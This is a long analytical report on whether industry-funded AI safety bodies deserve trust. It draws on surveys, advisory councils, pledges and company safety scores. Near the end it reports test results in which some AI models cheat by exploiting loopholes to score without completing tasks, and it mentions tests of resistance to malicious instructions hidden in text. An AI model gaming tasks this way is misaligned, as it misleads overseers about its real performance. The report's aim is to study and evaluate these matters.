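Whether hiding a sponsor preserves trust depends on the odds of exposure, as it does when a company hides an accident. Rules that require a group to name its funders make exposure much more likely. These rules protect readers, but they also mean that honest sponsors take the full loss of trust that others avoid by successfully hiding their funding.

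Requiring experts to declare a conflict of interest can also make their advice worse, according to research cited by Besley and colleagues. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned their audience. An AI body that lists its corporate funders gives readers useful information, but the disclosure does not make its advice more impartial.

The main AI councils and alliances name their founding companies, as the tobacco companies did in the *Frank Statement*, so they are not front groups in the sense of hiding their sponsors. If an openly sponsored AI body conceals anything, it is more likely to be which studies the companies turned down or which findings they asked it to leave out.

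### Surveys about AI companies and joint bodies

The experiments concerned food and the environment, so they cannot establish how much trust a safety body loses when an AI company's name is attached to it. Surveys about AI can show whether people distrust AI companies, but not how much a company's funding would reduce their trust in a safety body.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in June 2018, when the Partnership on AI was less than two years old. 41% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. Trust in the Partnership was also relatively high, but about one in five people answered "don't know" when asked about it and other less familiar organisations. Because few people knew the Partnership,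 the survey included a short description of it, so the answers reflect what people thought of the idea more than its reputation.

Specialists also trusted the Partnership on AI fairly well. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 meant "a fair amount of trust", they gave the Partnership an average of 1.89, compared with 1.74 for the United Nations and 1.98 for the European Union. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. Only 17% of the researchers invited took part, and those who cared most about AI governance may have been the most likely to reply.

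The two surveys also show how much trust depends on the audience. The American public gave the US military an average of 1.56 on the same kind of scale, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. A partner that reassures the public could therefore put off the engineers a safety body needs to recruit.

All these answers came before ChatGPT made AI an everyday concern. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the detailed results, 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the companies, and 5% in the government (Pew Research Center, 2026).

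Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53%, while the share among Democrats rose from 59% to 65%. This resembles the political difference that Drummond and colleagues found. But after Trump returned to office, Republicans also became more confident in the government and Democrats much less confident, so the change may reflect who was in power more than a settled view of business.

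Verasight, a survey company, asked a question closer to the dispute over SAFA. It surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, a week before Google published its plan for a regulatory organisation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought they served both purposes equally, and 33% were unsure.

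Among survey respondents with an opinion, 64% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation mainly benefited the companies, even though asking for regulation of one's own industry could look like speaking against one's own interest. The answer they chose described rules that would favour established firms, which is close to Gomez's complaint about a cartel. The survey does not show whether they were right, but it suggests that AI companies cannot count on winning trust merely by calling for rules.

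Gallup's 2025 survey is still somewhat encouraging for joint bodies. Vigers and Lall report that 53% of Americans wanted companies to work together on shared rules, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to write rules. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own. The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently support more than one approach.

On testing, 72% wanted independent experts to evaluate AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. A body that let companies agree on rules but left testing to outsiders would fit these preferences fairly well. SAFA's plan to accredit auditors comes close, provided that people see the auditors as independent. SAFA would fit the preferences less well if it tested models itself with its founders' money.

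The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked Americans who should decide how expert-level and superhuman AI develops. Respondents ranked technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. A campaign group's survey deserves some caution, but the preference for scientists over companies matches Gallup's results.

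Taken together, the surveys give a mixed answer on whether people prefer companies or the government.

| Survey | Question | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Confidence to manage AI in the public's interest | 41% | 26% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | A great deal or quite a bit of confidence to use AI responsibly (companies) or regulate it effectively (government) | 8% | 5% |
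| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI systems before release | 37% | 48% |
| Verasight, 2026 | Who should have the final say when the two disagree about safety | 16% | 49% |

Pollsters found slightly or much more confidence in companies than in the government, but more support for having the government test models or make the decisions. People can doubt that officials are competent and still not want companies to overrule them. An industry body that cites low confidence in government as a reason to trust it instead would be misreading the public. The fall from 41% to 8% exaggerates any decline in trust, because the two surveys offered different answer options. Another 25% in Pew's survey had "some" confidence in the companies.

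### Low trust and rising use

People do not always act on the distrust they express. Besley and colleagues note that patients say they worry about researchers' financial interests and want to know about them. Yet studies have found that patients are not much less likely to enrol in a clinical trial when such interests exist, perhaps because a patient can distrust a drug company and still want the treatment.

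Something similar seems to be happening with AI. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 American adults in June 2026, found that use of AI had risen significantly over the past year while trust in it stayed low and largely unchanged. Young adults, many of whom use AI, have become especially wary of businesses that use it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Among all adults, it fell from 31% to 27%.

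Customers who distrust a company but keep using its products give it little commercial reason to join a stricter safety body. Their views could matter more through politics. In Verasight's survey, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of risky AI systems, and 89% wanted compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Even so, trust is a weak guide to policy views, since Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that people's trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict whether they supported developing it.

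Nearly all of this evidence is American. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while those in North America and Europe are more sceptical, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An industry body that wants to be trusted abroad may therefore need a different partner in each region. A government agency might help more in Southeast Asia than it did in Besley's American experiments.

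## What well-known people and companies add to a safety body

Founders whose own names put people off can recruit people whom the public or officials already respect, such as a famous scientist as an adviser or a former cabinet secretary as chief executive. Few outsiders will read the body's charter, but many will assume that such a person checked it before joining. They should rely less on that assumption if the same person would also have joined a body with no real powers.

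### What an outsider can infer from a name

A well-known member can bring expertise, such as the ability to tell a demanding test from an easy one. People may also expect a more impartial verdict from someone who doesn't work for the companies. Expertise and independence help only if the body lets the member see the evidence and act on it. But a respected person risks their reputation by joining a sham body, so their decision to join can suggest that the body is serious before it has done anything.

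Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new body is serious, meaning that it will inspect its members and act on what it finds. Otherwise it is hollow. A respected researcher would have a 60% chance of joining a serious body and a 30% chance of joining a hollow one. Out of 100 such bodies, the researcher would join 18 of the 30 serious ones and 21 of the 70 hollow ones. If the researcher joins, the chance that the body is serious rises from 30% to 46% (18 in 39).

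The table applies the same method to other events. The last three rows start from 46% because they concern a careful researcher who has already joined.

| Event | Chance before | Probability of the event if serious | Probability of the event if hollow | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful researcher joins | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 46% |
| A less careful researcher joins | 30% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 34% |
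| A careful researcher declines | 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20% |
| A year passes without the member resigning publicly | 46% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 58% |
| The member resigns publicly within the year | 46% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 10% |
| The member stays silent under a contract that forbids speaking | 46% | 1 | 1 | 46% |

A celebrity who accepts most invitations brings a safety body publicity but little evidence that it is credible. A specialist who often turns companies down provides more evidence by joining, because the strength of the evidence depends on how selective members are, not how famous they are.

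Outsiders also rarely hear who declined. Suppose founders approach five careful researchers, who decide independently. Using the probabilities in the table, the chance that at least one accepts is 99% for a serious body and 83% for a hollow one. Outsiders who learn only that somebody accepted should therefore raise their estimate that the body is serious from 30% to about 34%, not 46%.

Several members are stronger evidence than one if each decided independently to join. Three careful researchers who did so would raise the chance from 30% to 77%. If two of them joined because they trusted the first, the chance should stay close to 46%, the figure for one researcher alone.

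A year without public resignations is informative only if members would be likely to resign from a hollow body and explain why. Many conscientious people would stay, hoping to do some good from the inside. If only 10% of them would resign publicly, rather than 40%, such a year raises the chance that the body isn't hollow from 46% to just 47%.

Someone who can resign after six months with their reputation intact risks little by joining, and may not look closely at the body first. When leaving is easy, outsiders therefore learn less from an appointment and more from a member's decision to stay.

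The calculation can also mislead when founders choose people who sincerely hold opinions that suit the founders. Clarence Cook Little, for example, already believed cancer was largely hereditary, so he could direct the tobacco companies' research committee without feeling he was risking his reputation.

### The people SAFA's founders considered

SAFA's working group had a list of prominent candidates by September 2026. 李 reports that the names under discussion for its senior posts included:

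- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

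The working group had not formally approached some of these people, and it was unclear whether all of them were still under consideration. The companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and had also contacted Prabhakar, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). No appointment had become public by 5 December.

A list of candidates is much weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the founders of a hollow body could easily draw up the same list. It does give some idea of whom the founders wanted to reassure. Krishnan would be familiar to a Republican White House and Prabhakar to Democrats, so appointing both might help SAFA survive a change of government. Rice would bring experience handling secrets, which matters because Nguyen and colleagues worried about what a testing body might discover. Friedberg has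 co-hosted a podcast with David Sacks, the adviser who talked Trump out of the review order in May.

None of those four is known mainly for testing AI models. If the founders choose a chief executive from among them, SAFA's technical credibility will depend largely on its scientific advisers, who may have no power to overrule anyone.

Barnes and Christiano have the necessary expertise, but both have ties that SAFA would need to manage. METR evaluates models for AI companies and might want SAFA's accreditation, so Barnes would have to stay out of that decision. Christiano has ties to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, one of the companies whose conduct he would advise on. He also advises the government centre whose work might overlap with SAFA's. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small and the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for or with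 the companies that build them.

The two also know each other's work well. METR grew out of a team that Barnes led at a research centre Christiano had founded. If both joined, outsiders should not treat their decisions as fully independent judgements.

Candidates can make their acceptance more informative by setting conditions. For example, Barnes could agree to advise SAFA only if its charter let her see unreleased models and publish her objections. She would have the most bargaining power before accepting, while the founders still needed her name for the launch. If she published the conditions, outsiders could check them instead of guessing why she joined.

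### Google's council of 2019

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted little more than a week before a dispute over its members ended it. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Google also appointed Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

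More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. According to Zhang and Dafoe, outside campaign groups joined the protest, which was also about Gibbens. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within days of the announcement. Google then dissolved the council before it met.

A well-known member who reassures one audience can therefore alienate another. James might have helped Google with conservatives in Washington, some of whom accused the company of political bias. Many employees took her appointment as a sign that Google wanted political cover more than advice. The respected academics on the list did not make up for that, and some of them had to defend their decision to take part.

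SAFA's founders face a similar choice if they appoint people from both political parties. Staff at the three companies may object to a nominee the White House likes, and engineers who threaten to quit have more influence over an AI lab than most members of the public do.

Google's complete control over the council was a more serious weakness than the choice of any one member. Google chose all eight members and could dissolve the council without anyone's consent, however widely admired it was. If the same eight people had served fixed terms under a charter that Google could not change, the council might have survived the protest.

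### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a group of psychologists, doctors and researchers to advise it on healthy use of ChatGPT and its video app Sora. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as also including asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The company acknowledged the limits of that role: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

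The council's first test came hours after its launch, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI first planned to release this "adult mode" in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026.

When the council met company representatives in January, members learned that OpenAI was going ahead with X-rated chat despite their earlier reservations. They were unanimous and furious, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to access the X-rated chat. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who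 had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

Figures supported the warning about children. OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and roughly 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system could have misclassified as many as 12 million of them.

None of this was public at the time. On 27 February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described the company as working closely with experts from the council while it prepared a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. That may well have been true of the feature, but a reader could easily have assumed that the experts were content with the company's plans, when they had all opposed one of the most important plans a month earlier.

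Anyone who took the members' silence as a good sign would have been misled for about two months. The public learned of the dispute in March from the Journal's unnamed sources. News reports at the launch counted eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's announcement listed six. People leave councils for many reasons, including lack of time, so an unexplained departure is much weaker evidence than a public resignation.

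By then, OpenAI had dropped the plan. It postponed adult mode in early March, saying other products had priority, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. The advisers' objections were one of several reasons, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

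Investors may have been the deciding influence. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". They had also seen xAI, a competitor, get into trouble when its Grok chatbot generated illegal sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

The outcome matched the council's advice, but the advice alone had not been enough in January. The postponement came before the Journal's article, so the article did not cause it, but the "suicide coach" remark may have made the feature harder to defend afterwards. If so, the council's advice had more influence after it leaked than it had in private.

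The council appears to have been more useful on smaller decisions. OpenAI says individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and influenced the tone of those messages. Experts can improve a product in this way when the company already wants to build it. With adult mode, the question was whether they could stop a product, and the company had given them no power to do that.

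A right to publish its objections would have helped the council without giving it a veto. If members could have released a joint objection 30 days after delivering it, the January warning would have become public in February. OpenAI could still have gone ahead, but its customers, investors and users' parents would have known what its own experts thought.

### Do people accept decisions because experts made them?

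Experiments on content moderation have tested whether expert involvement makes the public more willing to accept a decision. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts, and attributed each one to either paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users.

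Participants in a study of content moderation considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier work had suggested that juries would seem the most legitimate because they are independent and represent the public. This is encouraging for companies that appoint experts, but removing a post is much less consequential than releasing a frontier model.

But participants' views of a decision's legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it. This resembles the finding that people cared more about how strict an advisory board's recommendation was than about how many of its members came from industry. Well-known experts may therefore help least with unpopular decisions, which are the ones a safety body most needs people to accept. For example, if SAFA delayed a popular product, disappointed customers might reject the decision even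 if distinguished scientists were behind it.

Expertise is also less persuasive when people suspect the experts' motives. Zhang and Dafoe cite research on genetically modified food, which scientists broadly agree is safe to eat. Only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood its health effects very well, and Americans believed the scientists were motivated more by concern for their industry than for the public.

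In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Americans trusted university researchers more than any other group to develop AI. Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, compared with 44% for technology companies. None of SAFA's six reported candidates is known mainly as a university researcher. The founders may have been thinking more about officials and AI specialists, who would recognise names most of the public would not.

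Meta's Oversight Board gives its well-known members more power than most advisory councils do. Meta created the board to review its decisions about posts, and the first members included a former Danish prime minister and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the board's recommendations on wider policy. The board publishes its rulings, so outsiders can see when the company disagrees with it.

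An AI safety body could copy that arrangement. SAFA's advisers, for instance, might have the final say on whether a laboratory had broken a published standard, while the companies kept control of the standard itself. This limited power would give the advisers' expertise some effect, and outsiders could judge the advisers by their rulings.

### What a broad membership shows

Recruiting well-known companies has different effects from recruiting well-known people. A company joins because its managers expect some benefit, and its representatives can lose their jobs if they ignore instructions. A famous company may also reduce public trust in the safety body. Americans in the 2018 survey had less confidence in each large technology company they were asked about than in "tech companies" as a group. More than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook to develop AI, though the survey took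 place soon after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data.

Broad membership is valuable because a safety standard only affects the companies that follow it. If three laboratories accept a rule on testing for biological risks but a fourth does not, the fourth could release a model that the rule would have stopped. A rule agreed on by many companies is also less likely to merely describe what one of them already does.

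The easiest way to attract many members is to ask little of them. Suppose each of six invited companies has a 60% chance of signing a strict pledge and a 90% chance of signing a lenient one, and that they decide independently. All six would sign the strict pledge about 5% of the time and the lenient one about 53% of the time. An outsider who first thought the two kinds of pledge equally likely should, after seeing all six sign, put the chance that the pledge was strict at only about 8%.

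The calculation exaggerates how much the six signatures prove, because real companies watch one another and the president's personal involvement made the White House accord hard to refuse. Outsiders could also read the accord itself, which is better evidence of its strictness than the number of signatories. Counting members is most useful when a body has announced its members but not its rules.

An opponent's signature can be more revealing than the number of signatories. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company argued that each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Both companies still signed the accord. It lets each signatory set its own controls and hire its own auditor, so they could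 sign without giving up much of their position.

The accord's later additions are somewhat more demanding. At the December meeting, the companies agreed to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would monitor whether their models get into digital systems in unexpected ways. If Meta and Nvidia meet those dates and then accept common minimum standards, their membership will be better evidence, because they will have agreed to something they had argued against.

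Cohere's signature on the Paris call is harder to interpret. Less than two months earlier, Aidan Gomez had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel, yet his company signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps he was satisfied because governments took part and several smaller developers had signed too. Or he may have thought the call was too loose to hurt Cohere. The call's wording on testing leaves existing arrangements largely intact, which gives the second explanation some support.

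### Reading an absence

The table shows how unevenly some leading companies joined the two pledges of autumn 2026, and what role each had in the September plan for SAFA.

| Company | White House accord | Paris call | SAFA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Founder |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Founder |
| Google | Signed | Not signed | Founder |
| Meta | Signed | Not signed | Not expected in the first round |
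| Nvidia | Signed | Not signed | No role reported |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Signed | Not signed | No role reported |
| Microsoft | Not signed | Signed | No role reported |
| Cohere | Not signed | Signed | No role reported |
| Mistral AI | Not signed | Signed | No role reported |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all three columns, and no Chinese developer signed either pledge. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments also did not sign the Paris call, which remains open to new signatories.

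A company may be absent because it found the terms too strict or too weak, distrusted the founders, or was never invited. Meta's absence from SAFA's first round, for example, has at least two possible causes: Zuckerberg opposed joint standards, and the planners did not expect to include Meta until its models crossed their threshold. Critics who blame Meta for its absence and those who blame the founders could both be partly right.

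According to 李, some people in the industry worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry because developers of open models might have little say in its standards. The founders could test this explanation by offering those developers seats on the committee that sets the threshold. If Meta then declined, outsiders would have better reason to think it objected to joint standards themselves. If the founders refused to make the offer, the suspicion that they wanted to control a competitor would be more plausible.

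The largest AI laboratories were not part of the Open Secure AI Alliance when it launched in July 2026. Their absence is weak evidence that its standards are either demanding or poor, because a group that works mainly on open AI has less to offer companies that sell access to closed models. The alliance's members can improve their own systems and share defences, but they cannot commit the missing laboratories to testing their models before release.

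Absences from a safety body matter most when members and non-members have opposing commercial interests. If every developer of closed models backs one body and every developer of open models backs another, each body's standards may reflect what its members sell. A rule against publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would not hurt closed developers but could end an open developer's business. Closed developers' agreement on such a rule would therefore be weak evidence that safety required it, and support from even one major open developer would be much more persuasive.

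### Do varied coalitions persuade officials?

Officials have a practical reason to care who supports a proposal. If companies, campaigners and academics who usually disagree all support a rule, officials can expect fewer objections and probably fewer lawsuits. The groups may also have checked different parts of the rule. For example, engineers can tell whether a test is feasible, while consumer groups may notice that it ignores a common kind of harm.

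Political scientists have studied whether groups gain influence by lobbying together on US federal rules, which agencies publish in draft for comment before finalizing. Earlier studies had mixed results. In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change*, Nelson and Yackee (2012) argued that researchers also needed to look at the coalitions themselves. They found that coalitions could win changes to rules, and that agreement among the groups that lobbied mattered.

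Maraam Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2022) compared the recommendations in comments signed jointly by several organisations with what agencies adopted. Agencies were more receptive to coalitions that combined different types of organisation.

These studies give SAFA's founders a reason to recruit organizations unlike their own companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but all three sell access to closed frontier models and would benefit from rules that suit such models. Officials would learn more from a proposal that open-model developers, hospitals and consumer groups had also signed. But a mixed coalition takes longer to agree, and its members may settle their differences with vague wording. It would then lose some of its advantage, because officials cannot do much with a recommendation that every signatory reads differently.

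The evidence is of limited use for judging a body like SAFA. Groups may form coalitions mainly when they expect to win, which would make coalitions look more persuasive than they are. The research also covers civil servants reviewing written comments on detailed rules, whereas SAFA's founders first sought federal backing and failed at the White House, where a few executives took their objections directly to the president. A varied coalition might have helped them more with an agency that had to answer every serious comment in writing.

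## Whether member companies behave differently

A coalition can persuade officials without changing how its members behave. Frontier Model Forum members have better records on their public promises than most other AI companies, but they also differ from those companies in ways unrelated to the Forum. There is less evidence that an alliance changed what a company does, and much of it comes from the alliances themselves.

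### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included attacking their own models to find dangerous faults (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft, and marking AI-made audio and images. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done.

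The researchers turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One was whether a company included its AI systems in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others with their colleagues.

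On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Those eleven include Palantir, but the paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks by default because it does not build frontier models, which raises the average to 23%.

The scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no points for doing so, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could also earn a point for a commitment while doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection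 of child sexual exploitation.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. If membership and scores were unrelated, the members would fill the top six places only about once in 8,000 times. Membership and scores are therefore almost certainly linked, but the Forum may not have caused the higher scores.

Companies earned some of the points just by belonging to an alliance. Wang and colleagues credited Forum members with sharing information with other companies because the Forum facilitates it, and gave IBM and Salesforce the same credit because they belonged to the AI Alliance. But Forum members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, three months after the researchers' cut-off date. Before that, the Forum had only tried some preliminary briefings, so these points reflect membership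 more than any regular exchange of warnings.

The table shows the averages recalculated without the four indicators on information sharing. The last row also leaves out the four on marking audio and images, because companies that made neither got those points automatically.

| Indicators counted | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 134 of 180 points (74%) | 122 of 300 points (41%) |
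| Without information sharing | 114 of 156 (73%) | 108 of 260 (42%) |
| Without information sharing or marking | 90 of 132 (68%) | 73 of 220 (33%) |

The members' lead stays above 30 percentage points in every row, so it does not depend on credit for belonging to the Forum.

### Whether the members were different already

The members' lead could still be a selection effect, meaning that members already differed from outsiders before joining. Company size is an obvious possible explanation, since large companies can afford more safety staff and more people to write about their work. But among the ten outsiders, the five largest by revenue (Apple, Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce and Adobe) earned 61 of 150 points, the same as the other five. Without Apple, the other four large companies average about 48%, still far below the members.

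Early signing is another possible explanation. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The July group consisted of all six Forum members and Inflection, which never joined the Forum and scored 37%. This suggests that signing early was not enough by itself for a high score, although Inflection is an odd case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

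The type of model a company builds is harder to rule out as an explanation. The members were all developing general-purpose models at or near the frontier, and few of the outsiders were. Officials had written the July commitments for models more powerful than any then available. A promise to test whether models can help someone make biological weapons, for example, is more relevant to OpenAI than to Salesforce. The Forum's founders also limited membership to companies that built frontier models and showed a strong commitment to safety, so a good record was partly a condition of entry.

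Scores from before and after joining would help separate the Forum's effect from these differences. Suppose members scored 65% before the Forum existed and 74% afterwards, while similar outsiders rose from 35% to 41%. Members gained 9 points and outsiders 6, so the Forum might account for only 3 points of the 33-point gap that the later scores alone would show.

Amazon and Meta come closest to such a test because they joined in May 2024, ten months after the founders. By the end of that year, each scored 67%, well above the outsiders' average. Seven months is a short time to build bug bounty programmes, testing teams and safety research from nothing, so much of their lead probably predates their membership. The founders averaged 78%. Longer membership might explain the difference, but the founders also included the three companies most associated with frontier models.

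*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about matters such as training data, risks and use. It allows a rough before-and-after comparison because the previous edition appeared in the month that Amazon and Meta joined the Forum. Between the two editions, Amazon lost 2 points and Meta lost 29. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lost between 5 and 14 points, and Microsoft declined to take part.

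These losses do not prove that companies became more secretive, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Comparing Amazon with Meta partly avoids this problem, since the same changes applied to both. They joined the same forum in the same month, yet their scores moved very differently.

All five Forum members in the index finished in the middle. IBM, which belongs to the AI Alliance but not the Forum, had the highest score, 95, although it had earned only 53% of the points for the White House promises. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. Members' apparent lead therefore depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

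### Grades for nine leading developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) allows a fairer comparison in one respect, because all nine companies in it develop advanced general-purpose models. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence covering 37 indicators. The evidence, gathered by 3 June, included company documents, safety test results, news reports and answers to a questionnaire.

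The four Forum members in the Index took the top four places. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. On a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C, the members averaged 2.07. The five non-members (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.64, just below a D-minus.

xAI is the most useful comparison among the non-members because it is American and competes directly with the leading members. It had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. But xAI received an F overall, and reviewers found nothing in its practice that linked a breach of its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

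The gap persists among companies that all build advanced models, but one close comparison does not show that the Forum caused it. A company whose leaders care less about safety may also be less likely to join. The Index also has the same weakness as the White House scores, because the institute relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

Members' grades have held up somewhat better than non-members'. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI's grade fell, Meta's rose, and those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed the same. Three of the four previously graded non-members received lower grades. The institute added two indicators between these editions, on military use and serious incidents, which may account for some of the changes.

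### Weaker promises to pause

A promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous is among the most demanding a company can make. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four Forum members in the Index had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain limits. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival behaved less cautiously. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

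These retreats are strong evidence that membership does not keep companies to their promises. The companies had an understandable reason, since a laboratory that stops alone may lose customers to one that carries on. An alliance could in principle solve that problem by arranging for everyone to stop together, but the Forum's three tasks do not include this.

Even if the Forum took on the task, its six American members would not be enough. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Their statements were all conditional on several leading companies in different countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms outsiders could verify. No company promised to go first, and the proposals did not settle what would trigger a pause or who would decide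 when it ended.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the Index as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. But the companies were still adding other material to their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the company's internal use of models, for example, and Meta's describes threats in more detail. The institute linked these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so the Forum may not deserve credit for them.

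Later in the year, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Giving up a planned release is a much clearer change in conduct than revising a document. But nothing public connects the decision to the Forum, so it is evidence about OpenAI more than about the alliance.

Model tests also suggest that membership does not guarantee a common standard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results published in December 2026 by the safety company Gray Swan, which measured how often models cheated by exploiting a loophole to score well without completing a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

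By then, OpenAI and Google had belonged to the same forum for more than three years. The comparison is harsh on Google because Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line, and two of Google's larger models came first in a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

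### What Forum members did together

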